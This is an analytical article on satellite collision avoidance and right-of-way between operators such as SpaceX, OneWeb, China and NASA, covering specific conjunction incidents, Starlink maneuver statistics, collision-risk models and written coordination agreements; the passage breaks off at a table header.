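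The engineers spoke by telephone at 17:30. The squadron had sent no new conjunction data messages. Data from LeoLabs, a company with its own radars, showed a low risk of collision. OneWeb acknowledged that its ephemerides were known to understate the uncertainty in its satellites' predicted positions. SpaceX therefore gave less weight to the warnings that relied on OneWeb's data. It also offered to move its satellite by manual command, but both sides agreed to wait for the next message.

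The flaw could easily have produced an alarming number. When the predicted miss distance is close to zero, the collision probability is inversely proportional to the area of the uncertainty cloud. If the calculated cloud is half its true width in both directions, the estimate is four times too high. An operator that overstates its precision can therefore alarm both sides when it predicts a near hit. When the predicted miss is distant, the estimate is instead too low, and a collision can look impossible.

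SpaceX told the regulator that the probability of a collision in the valid messages was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 during the discussions. OneWeb's figure of 1.3% was at least 130 times higher. SpaceX called its range "near the floor" of its maneuver threshold, but the whole range is above that threshold, so under its own policy SpaceX would have moved if the estimate had stayed there. Its advice to wait made sense for a satellite that could still maneuver 12 hours before the pass, because newer data might have made the maneuver unnecessary.

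In a second call at 19:15, OneWeb said that it would move OneWeb-0178, because its satellites needed more time than SpaceX's to plan a maneuver. Game theory predicts that the operator with the earlier decision deadline will move unless it is almost certain that the other will. OneWeb lacked that certainty because SpaceX, by its own account, had offered to move and then recommended waiting. OneWeb had to either act then or trust SpaceX to act later. It might not have needed to maneuver if SpaceX had firmly promised to move whatever the next message showed.

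OneWeb sent its maneuver plan at 22:50, just over 28 hours after its first email. A new message from the squadron then put the risk below the usual thresholds, and later messages lowered it further. OneWeb-0178 maneuvered anyway at 11:27 on April 3. The squadron measured the pass at 1,120 meters, and LeoLabs measured it at 1,072.

SpaceX argued from this that there had been no close call. Advanced Television's *SpaceX blasts OneWeb over “near miss” exaggeration* quotes the company's claim that the satellites would have missed each other even without a maneuver. The falling estimates before the burn support that claim, but the distance of 1,120 meters does not, because OneWeb had already changed its satellite's path. The later messages don't show that OneWeb decided badly either, since it had to choose before they existed.

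### Automation that the other side cannot predict

When OneWeb decided to move its satellite, it asked SpaceX to switch off automatic collision avoidance on Starlink-1546, and SpaceX confirmed that it had done so. OneWeb asked because it was about to calculate a burn based on the Starlink satellite's published path, and the satellite's software could have changed that path in response to the same conjunction. With the software off, OneWeb could rely on SpaceX to hold course as it intended.

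The arrangement worked, but it was clumsy. It took two phone calls, and for at least 16 hours Starlink-1546 would have needed a manual command to avoid any other object. Automation is not always an obstacle between these companies. In March 2020, after a warning about OneWeb-0052 and Starlink-1057, they agreed that the Starlink satellite should move, and its software carried out the maneuver. Both times, the companies assigned the roles before either satellite maneuvered. But in 2021 the automated satellite had to refrain from maneuvering, and it could not be relied on to do so while its software was running.

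The public dispute between OneWeb and SpaceX was mostly about who had switched off Starlink's automated collision-avoidance system and why. OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, first told The Verge that SpaceX had disabled it so that OneWeb could maneuver safely. He later told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision and had therefore turned the system off. SpaceX replied that OneWeb had requested the change and that Starlink-1546 had been able to maneuver the whole time.

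SpaceX also reported that, in the meeting with the regulator, OneWeb had offered to retract its earlier statements. OneWeb denied this in a filing on April 21. SpaceNews quotes OneWeb as saying that it "stands by its story as reported to the press" and had only remarked that press coverage can contain errors. But OneWeb also called the exchange between the two engineering teams "outstanding".

Both companies had something to gain from their versions of events. SpaceX wanted permission to move 2,825 planned satellites to lower orbits, which OneWeb opposed. On April 14, OneWeb had asked one of the regulator's commissioners to require SpaceX to coordinate closely with other operators and not rely on automation alone. Teslarati quotes McLaughlin as saying "it is not sufficient to say 'I've got an automated system.'" SpaceX's chronology still deserves a good deal of trust, because it gives exact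 times for emails and calls that OneWeb also had on record, and OneWeb disputed none of them in its reply, as quoted by SpaceNews. SpaceX was less careful when it wrote, in a passage that ccstartup reproduces, that its avoidance system "was and remains fully functional at all times". According to its own chronology, it had turned the system off on the satellite in question, though perhaps it meant that the system was in working order.

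McLaughlin's complaint is fair even if his account of the incident was wrong. An automatic system can make a satellite very good at avoiding collisions but also harder for other operators to plan around. OneWeb could deal with that by calling SpaceX, but China apparently could not when it faced the same problem three months later.

### No direct channel

In 2021 China's new space station orbited at about 390 kilometers with astronauts aboard. China's Mission to the United Nations (Vienna) told the Secretary-General in *Renseignements fournis conformément au Traité sur les principes régissant les activités* (2021) that the station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. Starlink-1095 had flown steadily at about 555 kilometers until May, then descended to about 382 kilometers by June 24 and stayed there. The station moved to avoid it on July 1. On October 21 the station moved to avoid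 Starlink-2305, which was maneuvering continuously. The mission said there was a risk of collision because the satellite's maneuver strategy was unknown and errors in its predicted orbit were hard to assess.

The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who tracks space activity from public orbital data, confirmed that both close passes occurred. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) reprints his analysis. On July 1 the station changed its orbit at 09:50 UTC, less than three and a half hours before a predicted pass within about a kilometer. Starlink-1095 appears to have made a small avoidance burn at around the same time, apparently without prior communication between the operators. In October the station moved almost 19 hours before the pass, and Starlink-2305 does not seem to have maneuvered to avoid it.

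If McDowell is right about July, this is the only case on record in which both satellites moved without either operator knowing the other's plans. No harm resulted, but the operators could not ensure that the two burns would add up rather than cancel out. Some doubt remains because public orbital data are coarse and poorly describe satellites under continuous thrust, and The Space Review knew of no second analysis that confirmed his distances.

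The United States Mission to the United Nations (Vienna) replied on January 28, 2022. Its note, *Nota verbal de fecha 28 de enero de 2022* (2022), stated that US Space Command had not found a significant probability of collision in either case and that neither pass had met its criteria for an emergency notification. The United States said it had been sending China such notifications since 2014 and would have sent one to China's designated contact if the danger had been real. It also knew of no attempt by China to contact Space Command, SpaceX or any other American body about the incidents before sending its note to the United Nations.

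China rejected both points. Its Foreign Ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, said Chinese authorities had emailed the American side several times after the incidents and received no reply. He also said the United States was in no position to set collision thresholds alone, according to Copernical. SpaceX might have helped settle the matter but did not respond to Breaking Defense's request for comment.

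The public evidence does not show which government is right about the emails. Both could be telling the truth if the messages went to an address that nobody monitored. The dispute matters less than it seems because Zhao was describing emails sent after the incidents. Neither government claims that the operators communicated before either pass, when they could still have agreed on who would move.

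The disagreement about danger is easier to explain, because distance alone is a poor guide to risk. The Space Review article called it puzzling that a predicted pass within one kilometer of a crewed station had triggered no alert, since NASA draws a box of 4 by 50 by 50 kilometers around the International Space Station and examines anything due to enter it. With the figures from the earlier worked example, a predicted miss of one kilometer gives a collision probability of about 1 in 3,300 if it lies along the wide axis of the uncertainty cloud, and practically zero if it lies along the narrow axis.

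According to SpaceX's filing in the OneWeb case, the squadron issued alerts that spring for passes that were within 72 hours, closer than one kilometer, and had a collision probability above 1 in 10,000. The American note does not specify which criteria Space Command applied to the Chinese station. If they were similar, a probability of 1 in 50,000, for example, would not have triggered an emergency notice but would have called for a maneuver under the International Space Station's threshold of 1 in 100,000. China's station may therefore have had good reason to move even though no alert was issued.

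China may also have calculated a higher collision risk than the United States did, because it had less information about the satellites' positions. SpaceX gave the squadron its satellites' ephemerides, with their uncertainties, for other operators to use. For anyone relying on radar alone, a satellite under continuous thrust could be almost anywhere near its last known path. The United States pointed out in its note that operators could register for free Space-Track accounts to see screening results and other operators' contact details, but it did not say whether the station's controllers had an account.

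SpaceX had no direct line to the station either. Bill Gerstenmaier, a company vice president, told a conference in November 2021 that SpaceX checked for close approaches to the Chinese station and passed the information to the State Department. "I don't know what happens after," he said. The July pass had left the station's controllers a few hours to act. China reported it in writing five months later, under a treaty article that asks states to report dangers to astronauts immediately, and the United States replied eight weeks after that.

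Coordination improved somewhat in February 2022, when China began publishing the station's orbit every day. China still prefers to raise complaints at the United Nations, while the American note urged direct contact between the two countries. China in Space's *China Lodges Informal Complaint Against Starlink, U.S. Commercial Satellite Constellations* describes another complaint about Starlink, which China made at an informal United Nations meeting in December 2025.

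A more practical change had come two months before that meeting. According to *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*, NASA had for years responded to possible collisions by writing to China, in effect, "You hold still, we'll maneuver around you." On October 1, 2025, China's space agency wrote first, telling NASA that it had found a conjunction and recommending that NASA's satellite hold still while China maneuvered its own. Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, announced this the next day at a congress in Sydney and said it had never happened before.

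A note of this kind settles right of way with little effort. It assigns both roles, and the recipient has every reason to comply because holding still uses no fuel. The sender spends fuel on the burn but gains certainty. But the method depends on only one side writing. If NASA and China both find the conjunction and their notes cross, each will have promised to move and told the other to stay. This could not happen when only NASA wrote. Now that China also writes, the two agencies need either a prompt acknowledgment or a rule about whose note prevails.

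Observers disagreed about why China wrote. The Space Review reported that it was unclear whether China had adopted a new policy out of concern for the space environment or simply had more to lose as it deployed its own large constellations. Self-interest would be an adequate motive, and possibly a more durable one than environmental concern. Sayers (2026) notes in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* that neither side shared more than it had to in the exchange.

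### Maneuvers and launches that nobody announced

A communication channel is of little use when one operator does not know there is anything to discuss. In the late-2025 pass described earlier, SpaceX estimated the collision probability at zero until the other operator's satellite maneuvered five hours before the pass. If the whole drop in miss distance, from about 9,000 meters to about 60, was along the orbit, a burn of about 17 centimeters per second was enough to cause it. A satellite could easily make a burn of that size as a routine correction without anyone on its operator's staff considering a Starlink satellite nine kilometers away.

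SpaceX draws the opposite lesson about automation from the one OneWeb drew in 2021. It says the satellite might not have dodged in time if a person had needed to approve the response. Both lessons can be right, since OneWeb had announced its burn and needed the other satellite to stay put, while here the other operator had announced nothing and a fast reaction was the only protection left. SpaceX has not given the date or named the other operator, so outsiders cannot check its account or hear the other operator's.

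On December 12, 2025, SpaceX's Michael Nicolls wrote that a satellite from a recent Chinese launch had passed about 200 meters from Starlink-6079, at an altitude of 560 kilometers. As far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with the operators of satellites already in orbit. Wall (2025), in *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*, also reports the response of CAS Space, the Chinese company that launched the rocket. The company said it chose all its launch times to avoid known objects, as its rules required. It added that the pass, if confirmed, had happened nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, when the launch mission was long over. The company offered to help and called for renewed collaboration between the two countries' space industries.

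The first public reports may have identified the wrong object. Particle.news' *Starlink Says Chinese Payload Passed 200 Meters From Its Satellite* relays an early identification by McDowell, who found a close pass by object 67001 at about 06:42 UTC. In January he instead identified object 66993, with a pass at about 03:30 UTC. The later identification fits CAS Space's statement better. The rocket lifted off at 04:03 UTC on December 10, so a pass at 03:30 on December 12 came about 47.5 hours after launch, and one at 06:42 would have come more than 50 hours after.

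McDowell thinks object 66993 may have been a 260-kilogram imaging satellite belonging to the United Arab Emirates. In Jonathan's Space Report (2026), he agrees with CAS Space that two days after launch is beyond the period that launch safety checks usually cover. American tracking data arrived too late for SpaceX to plan a burn, even though the Space Force had published orbits for this launch faster than for other recent ones. This leaves a gap in which the launch company has finished its work, the trackers have not yet identified each object, and only the new satellites' owners can tell others where the satellites are going.

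Those owners would have been hard to find, because the rocket carried nine satellites for customers in China, the Emirates, Egypt and Nepal, and McDowell could not identify the owner of one of them. The public accounts also leave unclear whether the satellite that came close to Starlink-6079 could steer. If it could not, Starlink-6079 was clearly the one that should yield, and SpaceX lacked only the data to act.

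SpaceX says such gaps are common. In a December 2025 report to its regulator, quoted by Altagrove, it complained that some operators of maneuvering satellites stop uploading ephemerides for long periods. Others share them only before a planned maneuver or after radar has flagged a dangerous conjunction, and some send them too late for screening. The last two habits are easy to overlook because these operators can truthfully say they take part. At a congress in October 2026, Nicolls showed a chart of operators that withhold their data. Chinese and Russian organizations were prominent on it, according to Sayers, but it also included some from the United States, Europe and Japan.

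### How the cases came to light

Each of these incidents became public because somebody had a reason to publicize it. ESA announced the Aeolus maneuver while it was seeking money for automated collision avoidance, with a funding decision due that November. OneWeb went to the press during a licensing fight. China made a formal complaint against an American company, and journalists noticed it about three weeks later. SpaceX described the two passes in 2025 while urging other operators to share their data, and it used one of them to promote its own tracking service. These motives don't make the accounts false, but they do affect which failures people hear about. Two small operators who lost each other's emails would have little reason to tell anyone. Starlink's prominence may reflect the size of its fleet and the attention it attracts more than any particular fault in how SpaceX coordinates.

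Successful coordination is even less visible. NASA sent its notes to China for years before Drew mentioned them on a conference panel. SpaceX told its regulator that it had coordinated with other operators many times, as it did with OneWeb, and the public learned of the March 2020 maneuver only because SpaceX needed an example. Without a count of the conjunctions that operators settled quietly, it is impossible to calculate a failure rate from the six failures.

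Even the operators probably miss some failures. If SpaceX had not detected the unannounced maneuver in late 2025, the two satellites would most likely have passed each other without anyone knowing how close they came. SpaceX's count of close approaches after unannounced maneuvers, which WFTV reported, suggests that there are many opportunities for this to happen.

The lack of collisions also offers little reassurance. By the final estimate, Aeolus and Starlink 44 had about a 2 in 1,000 chance of colliding if neither moved. Operators could mishandle several hundred conjunctions that serious before they should expect one collision.

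## What fleet records show about who moves in practice

SpaceX's twice-yearly reports to the Federal Communications Commission are better evidence of which operator usually gives way than six publicized close passes, which cannot establish a pattern. The reports include how often the company's satellites have maneuvered to avoid a collision. They now do so more than a thousand times a day, while SpaceX knows of very few maneuvers that other operators have made to avoid Starlink satellites.

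### Starlink's maneuvers and its changing threshold

| Half-year | Starlink's action threshold | Avoidance maneuvers |
|---|---|---|
| June to November 2024 | 1 in 1 million | 50,666 |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | lowered to 3 in 10 million | 144,404 |
| June to November 2025 | 3 in 10 million | 148,696 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 3 in 10 million | 207,152 |

In the latest half-year, SpaceX counted 65,137 maneuvers by its first-generation satellites and 142,015 by its second generation, an average of one every 76 seconds across the fleet. Its collision probability threshold for maneuvering was 1 in 100,000 in early 2022, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns*, and 1 in 1 million by late 2024, according to Space Intel Report (2024). SpaceX also applies limits on miss distance but does not specify them.

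The count nearly tripled in the half-year when SpaceX last lowered the threshold. As de Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, points out, this makes it hard to tell whether orbit itself had become more dangerous. The formula for collision probability gives a sense of how much a threshold can matter. A conjunction exceeds a threshold T if the predicted miss falls inside an ellipse of area

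2πσ₁σ₂ · ln(P₀ / T)

where P₀ is the probability for a predicted direct hit. If misses fall evenly across the plane, the number of maneuvers is proportional to this area. With standard deviations of 100 and 1,000 meters, as in the earlier example, P₀ is 1 in 2,000, and lowering T from 1 in 1 million to 3 in 10 million adds only about 19% to the maneuvers. With standard deviations twenty times as large, P₀ is about 1 in 800,000, and the same change multiplies the maneuvers by more than six. A lower threshold therefore mostly adds burns for badly tracked objects.

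Starlink's reported total rose from 50,666 maneuvers in six months to 144,404 in the next count, but part of that increase may not be real. Space Intel Report puts the late-2024 average at about 35 maneuvers per satellite per year, whereas 50,666 in six months comes to fewer than 15 a year per satellite for a fleet of 7,000. The two figures agree only for a fleet of about 2,900, so the 50,666 may cover only part of Starlink. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) compares the two totals directly and attributes 84,990 of the later maneuvers to second-generation satellites.

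The two latest half-years are easier to compare because the threshold stayed the same. Total maneuvers rose by 39%. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) puts the earlier rate at 36 maneuvers per satellite per year, and SpaceX's latest figures imply about 42. The fleet therefore grew by about 19%, and the rest of the increase came from each satellite moving more often. Starlink's own changes may have contributed. Alta Grove's *SpaceX*, an article about the company's December 2025 report, mentions a plan to lower 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 kilometers during 2026, which would take them through altitudes that other operators use.

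Outsiders cannot check these totals, and SpaceX's public figures are not always consistent. In *Reply To*, a post on the British Astronomical Association's forum, Privett quotes a securities filing in which SpaceX claims over 1,000 avoidance maneuvers a day in 2025. The totals SpaceX gave the FCC for December 2024 through November 2025 average about 800 a day.

Few other operators publish anything comparable. Amazon's satellite network, then called Kuiper and now Amazon Leo, used a threshold of 1 in 100,000, according to Chandramouli's *Overview of Space Sustainability* (2024). That is ten times stricter than the usual 1 in 10,000, but SpaceX's threshold is about 33 times stricter than Amazon's. Both companies have since signed AIAA's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), along with Iridium and OneWeb's parent company, Eutelsat. The document recommends 1 in 100,000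 for collisions that would create more than 50 pieces of debris, according to Ex Terra JSC's *Industry Leaders Unveil Expanded Orbital Safety Standards at Critical Moment*.

The FCC also requires Amazon to report its conjunctions twice a year, according to Payload's *FCC Approves Kuiper Debris Mitigation Plan*. If Amazon listed its encounters with Starlink separately, its reports would be a useful check on SpaceX's, because each company knows for certain only whether its own satellites moved.

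### How rarely other operators move for Starlink

In the half-year to November 2024, other operators moved their satellites for Starlink fewer than 10 times after coordinating with SpaceX, according to Space Intel Report. For the half-year to May 2026, SpaceX reports fewer than 20 such moves, not counting moves under standing agreements. It says it coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in that period and that its own satellite moved in most cases.

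Comparing 20 with 207,152 overstates the imbalance, because some of SpaceX's maneuvers were to avoid debris and dead satellites, which cannot move. SpaceX does not say how many. But the ten objects that Starlink satellites avoided most often were all satellites. Five were Chinese, four belonged to the Earth-imaging company Satellogic, and one belonged to Aerospacelab, a Belgian manufacturer. Starlink satellites made 13,541 maneuvers to avoid these ten, or 6.5% of the total.

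One of the ten was Honghu-2, an experimental satellite from the Chinese company Hongqing Technology. It led the list for June to November 2025 with 1,143 Starlink maneuvers, according to Bela in *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink*. In the next half-year it caused 1,740, almost ten a day, but dropped to second place behind another Chinese satellite. "Collision course" is too strong, since many of these burns were probably for risks that most operators would have ignored. Honghu-2 presumably crosses altitudes that hold thousands of Starlink satellites, so a different one moved each time. But the same two operators were involved throughout, and a convention could grow out of that repetition.

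### Whether this amounts to a convention

The numbers could reflect an unwritten convention among operators that the more cautious and more automated party yields. They could also result from Starlink's size, the amount of debris and SpaceX's low threshold for maneuvering, without any convention.

A fleet of 10,000 satellites takes part in so many conjunctions that it would make most of the maneuvers even if operators took turns. But then the satellites it met would move about as often as Starlink did in those same conjunctions. If a coin toss had decided every conjunction with the ten satellites on SpaceX's list, those ten would have made thousands of burns in six months. SpaceX knows of fewer than 20 by all other operators combined, outside its agreements. The size of the fleet explains the total but not the imbalance, and since all ten objects are satellites, debris does not explain it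 either. (Some of the ten may be unable to steer, and SpaceX may not hear of every burn.)

The difference in thresholds explains much more about who moves. When the collision risk lies between two operators' thresholds, only the more cautious operator has a reason to move, as game theory predicts. With the tracking assumed in the worked example, about 78% of the conjunctions above SpaceX's threshold have a collision probability below 1 in 10,000, so most operators would not act on them, whichever operator had the other satellite.

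That leaves about 22% in which both sides have a reason to move, or nearly 3,000 conjunctions for the ten satellites. Poorer tracking would shrink that number, perhaps to almost nothing. But if even a few hundred remain, thresholds alone do not explain why the other operators did not move. Many of them need a day or more to plan a burn, so they would often have had to decide before the Starlink satellite moved. Either they were counting on Starlink to move, which is how a convention works, or they were not watching, or their satellites could not steer. SpaceX's counts do not show which.

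According to Pultarova, Starlink satellites avoid both debris and working satellites, without SpaceX first settling with the other operator who should dodge. When SpaceX cannot find contact details for the operator of a satellite that poses a high risk, it takes responsibility for the maneuver itself. This behavior resembles a unilateral policy that other operators, including those who are hard to reach, can safely rely on. It is not a convention in David Lewis's sense, because SpaceX's decision to dodge does not depend on what it expects the other operator to do.

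When operators do negotiate, the roles can be reversed. If another operator's satellite is passing through Starlink's working altitudes, SpaceX usually agrees that the passing satellite will deal with the conjunction well in advance and that Starlink will take over close to the time of closest approach. If the other operator does too little, the Starlink satellite can still move. This makes good use of Starlink's late decision deadline, although the other operator may be tempted to leave everything to SpaceX. SpaceX says such agreements make it difficult to count how often others move. The figure of fewer than 20 therefore omits the encounters in which other operators had promised to act first.

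SpaceX does not treat yielding as a settled duty. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Amazon Clash on Satellite Collision Risks* reports that after a launch for Amazon on February 12, 2026, SpaceX complained to the FCC that Starlink satellites had been forced to make 30 avoidance maneuvers within hours. It also reports Amazon's reply that SpaceX had caused the congestion by lowering its own satellites. SpaceX would have had little reason to complain about the maneuvers if both companies accepted a convention that Starlink yields.

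The records also don't show whether Starlink moves so often because it is cautious or because it is automated, since it has both the lowest known threshold for moving and the largest automated fleet. Amazon Leo may eventually help answer this. Chandramouli describes Leo's collision avoidance as automated too, so if Starlink still does nearly all the moving when the two fleets meet, its lower threshold will be the likelier reason.

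### How many operators share their paths

Starlink satellites reliably move, but SpaceX cannot know in advance what path many of the satellites they meet will follow. SpaceX counted 164,000 close approaches after unannounced maneuvers in six months. If the roughly 650 other maneuvering satellites account for all of these approaches, that is about 250 per satellite. Only about half of those satellites' operators share flight paths, and without this information tracking systems can lose a satellite for hours or days, according to WFTV.

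*Today's Challenges in Space Situational Awareness* (Kelso, 2026) provides a partly independent check on SpaceX's figure of one half. Kelso runs CelesTrak, a service that collects orbital data from operators. In April 2026 it received data for 11,571 of about 14,985 active satellites, or about 77%, but 10,190 of those it covered were Starlinks. Without Starlinks, coverage falls to about 29%. That is compatible with SpaceX's figure, since Kelso counts satellites instead of operators and includes many that never come near Starlink or cannot steer. Some operators may also share data only with the Space Force.

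Even when operators share their data, it may not reach the people who need it. Kelso cites an active satellite that the US tracking network had not tracked for 240 days, although its operator was uploading its position every day. He says the military uses such uploads to screen for conjunctions but rarely to correct its catalog. Some operators also refuse, for political reasons, to deal with a private company, and Alta Grove reports that the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs has therefore acted as a go-between in several conjunctions.

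SpaceX's list of failures shows how often missing data actually prevented a dodge. In the half-year to May 2026 it recorded 22 cases in which a Starlink satellite did not reduce the risk as intended:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking, mostly of objects that cannot steer | 12 |
| Newly launched objects without adequate screening or predictions | 5 |
| Warnings delayed by an outage of Space-Track | 3 |
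| Maneuvering satellites with an inaccurate ephemeris or none | 2 |

In late 2024 SpaceX had reported 100 such cases. Seven involved uncooperative satellites that maneuvered late, and 11 involved poor predictions from the other operator, according to Space Intel Report. The improvement is probably real, although severe solar storms accounted for another 25 of the earlier cases. The 2026 count suggests that uncoordinated maneuvers rarely defeat Starlink's avoidance system altogether, but it excludes conjunctions that SpaceX never detected.

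### How much depends on continued maneuvering

If Starlink does nearly all the yielding, much of the safety of low orbit depends on its ability to keep yielding. Thiele and colleagues estimated the expected time until a possible collision if every satellite suddenly stopped maneuvering and lost control of its orientation, for example after a solar storm or a software failure. They call this time the CRASH Clock, short for Collision Realization And Significant Harm.

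They divide low orbit into shells one kilometer thick, count the satellites, rocket bodies and tracked debris in each, and treat the objects like molecules of a gas. The expected number of collisions per second in a shell is

Γ = vV · Σ nᵢnⱼAᵢⱼ

where v is the average relative speed, about 10 kilometers per second, V is the shell's volume, nᵢ and nⱼ are the densities of two types of object, and Aᵢⱼ is the target area for a collision between them. The sum takes each pair of types once and halves the term for two objects of the same type. Adding up the shells and inverting the total gives the Clock.

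The result was 164 days for January 2018, 5.5 days for June 2025 and 2.5 days for May 2026. The chance of at least one possible collision within 24 hours is 17% at 5.5 days and 33% at 2.5 days. For June 2025, the corresponding time for collisions involving a Starlink satellite was about 6 days, so most of the risk came from collisions involving Starlink.

The calculation counts a possible collision whenever two satellites pass within 10 meters of each other, or a satellite and a piece of debris pass within 5 meters. It uses these limits because a Starlink satellite can be 29 meters long, and two of them tumbling at random could touch at 10 meters. With limits of 4.8 and 2.4 meters, the 2025 figure is 23 days instead of 5.5. Simulations with the satellites' actual orbits agreed with the gas model to within a factor of two on how often objects pass within a kilometer or 100 meters, but they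 did not test how often objects collide.

The 2018 figure suggests that the 10-meter version is too pessimistic as a forecast. Most tracked objects then were debris, dead satellites and rocket stages that nobody could steer. If 164 days had been the typical time between real collisions, there should have been about two a year, but there were far fewer. Kelso similarly notes that today's 2,800 dead satellites and 2,180 rocket bodies are not colliding with one another, and he warns against assuming that maneuvers have prevented many disasters. But his comparison is weak evidence about the altitudes where Starlink operates, which are more than ten times as crowded as the worst debris belt. The collision rate rises with the square of the density, so the Clock's steep decline is more convincing than any single value.

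The calculation also assumes that routine corrections stop, including those that keep Starlink satellites away from each other, so it does not show how many collisions Starlink prevents by dodging other operators' satellites. It also does not predict a runaway chain of collisions, which Thiele and colleagues say would take decades or centuries to develop.

Partial losses of control have happened, though a complete loss may be unlikely. In a storm in May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit maneuvered within three days to hold their altitude, and the unpredictable drag made collisions very difficult to forecast. Later that year, Space-Track's warnings to SpaceX failed three times, for 9 to 24 hours each, and a SpaceX ground service was down for 17 hours. SpaceX got through these outages with warnings from other sources, including LeoLabs.

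### Whether crossing a threshold should trigger a burn

Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, objects to software that moves a satellite solely because the collision probability has crossed a threshold. Two conjunctions with the same probability may call for different responses if one involves old data or a satellite that can maneuver. A burn may also surprise another operator and make that operator's forecasts wrong, which could prompt a second burn and create new conjunctions. At the European Space Agency, crossing the threshold starts preparations for a maneuver but does not by itself trigger one.

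Oktenli proposes authorizing small, reversible corrections in advance, because requiring a person to approve every burn could be dangerous at this scale. He would narrow the software's authority when the data are old, the models give conflicting results or the other operator cannot be reached, but the satellite could still carry out the safest response already approved.

Doubts about the data strengthen his case. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" because operators cannot tell real threats from statistical noise. Kelso routinely finds thousands of satellites whose catalog positions differ by more than 25 kilometers from the positions their operators supply.

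The case for caution starts from the same poor data. Suppose the position error has standard deviations of 1 and 10 kilometers. Even a predicted direct hit then has a probability of only 1 in 200,000, so an operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would never dodge that object, even if it was going to hit. ISS Tracker's *Improved thresholds and SSA accuracy can reduce most satellite collision risk* quotes an estimate that typical operators remove only about 7% of their collision risk with that threshold, and that lowering it to 1 in 1 million and making tracking ten times as accurate would leave 8% of the risk. Because the estimate combines both changes, it supports better tracking as much as more burns.

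Avoidance maneuvers leave some risk of collision. Hugh Lewis, a space sustainability expert at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that this risk is about one in a million per maneuver, which becomes significant after a million maneuvers. That figure is probably too high for Starlink satellites, because they now start to maneuver at a lower risk than that. It would imply 0.2 expected collisions from their maneuvers in the latest half-year. If each maneuver instead cut the risk to one-thirtieth of SpaceX's threshold, the margin NASA advises, the total would be about 0.002. When SpaceX used this kind of calculation against Amazon's launch, Amazon replied that the FCC had already found that the method may not "provide a reasonable measure of risk".

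There is a strong case for moving early on weak evidence when the other object is debris, because a fragment will not react to the burn. Oktenli's objection matters most when the other object is a satellite that can steer, and changing the threshold would not help much in that case. He wants operators to tell each other who has accepted responsibility for the maneuver, for what period, and when the arrangement ends. SpaceX's agreements with the operators of passing satellites already settle who is responsible and when, but they cover only the operators that have signed.

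## Written rules and agreements on right of way

The January 2021 *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* between NASA and SpaceX is the clearest written rule on which satellite moves. It covers encounters between Starlink satellites and NASA spacecraft, including the International Space Station. The Starlink satellite takes evasive action, and the NASA spacecraft keeps to its planned path.

### The duty to hold course

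NASA promised not to maneuver in response to a possible conjunction, so that its spacecraft and a Starlink satellite would not "inadvertently maneuver into one another". Holding course uses no fuel, but the duty to do so matters as much as the duty to yield, because the Starlink satellite's burn may fail to open a gap if the NASA spacecraft leaves its published path, even for a routine correction.

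To keep its spacecraft predictable, NASA sends their ephemerides, with uncertainties, to the Space Force for screening. SpaceX receives the results at least three times a day and uploads them to its satellites. The agreement sets no general notice period, but if a NASA mission needs to make an unscreened maneuver within 24 hours, NASA must contact SpaceX and supply new conjunction data messages. In an emergency, it must give at least 8 hours' warning. Starlink's software can use a warning that short because it can still change its avoidance plans after the rest of its schedule is locked.

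To prevent some conflicts, SpaceX also agreed to release new satellites at least five kilometers above or below the space station's orbit and to plan its operations to avoid the box NASA monitors around the station.

NASA holds course "unless otherwise informed by SpaceX", so SpaceX can hand back the duty to move, for example after a thruster fails. But if SpaceX doesn't notice the failure in time, the NASA spacecraft would hold course while the Starlink satellite was unable to dodge. A NASA team that needs a day or more to plan a burn could pass its decision deadline before learning that the Starlink satellite had not moved. SpaceX's arrangement with operators whose satellites pass through Starlink's altitudes is safer in this respect, because the slower operator acts first and Starlink can still move if that fails.

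The agreement is weak as a legal promise. Each side has to make only "reasonable efforts" and can leave on 180 days' notice, and the text creates no new grounds for a lawsuit. The agreement expires within ten years. But it needs little enforcement, because each side does best by keeping to its role as long as it expects the other to do the same.

### Why one yielding fleet is not enough

SpaceX's agreement with NASA is not exclusive, so SpaceX could offer the same terms to every other operator, but that would settle only the conjunctions that involve Starlink. Suppose Starlink and four other large fleets share a range of altitudes, and each pair of fleets has 1,000 conjunctions a year that require a burn. The five fleets form ten pairs, and Starlink belongs to four of them. If Starlink always yields, it makes 4,000 burns a year, and the other 6,000 conjunctions still have no rule. With ten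 fleets, Starlink's agreements would cover a fifth of the conjunctions.

The five fleets could instead agree on a ranking in which each yields to every fleet above it. This would settle who yields in every pair, but the fleet at the bottom would make 4,000 burns a year and the fleet at the top would make none. The fleets could also negotiate in pairs, which would take ten agreements. With 70 operators, roughly the number that had joined the US traffic coordination system by August 2026, it would take 2,415 agreements.

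The operator of a large automated fleet would also struggle to meet NASA's obligations under the agreement. NASA has to give eight hours' warning even in an emergency. In 2023, Starlink satellites typically left about five hours between planning a maneuver and starting it, so SpaceX could not have met that standard without slowing down its software. Each Starlink satellite also now makes an avoidance maneuver about every nine days on average. If SpaceX promised another operator that a satellite would hold course, the satellite would sometimes have to move anyway to avoid something else.

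### Priority by ability to maneuver

The Space Safety Coalition, a group of satellite operators and other space organizations, has tried to write a rule for everyone, adding "rules of the road" to its guidelines in April 2023, according to SpaceNews. Its *Best Practices for the Sustainability of Space Operations* (2024) sorts spacecraft into five classes: those that cannot maneuver; minimally maneuverable ones, which can change their orbits only slightly, for instance by adjusting their air drag; manually maneuverable ones, which can change course easily and at short notice; automated ones, which decide on avoidance maneuvers without human confirmation; and crewed ones.

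| Pairing | Who moves |
|---|---|
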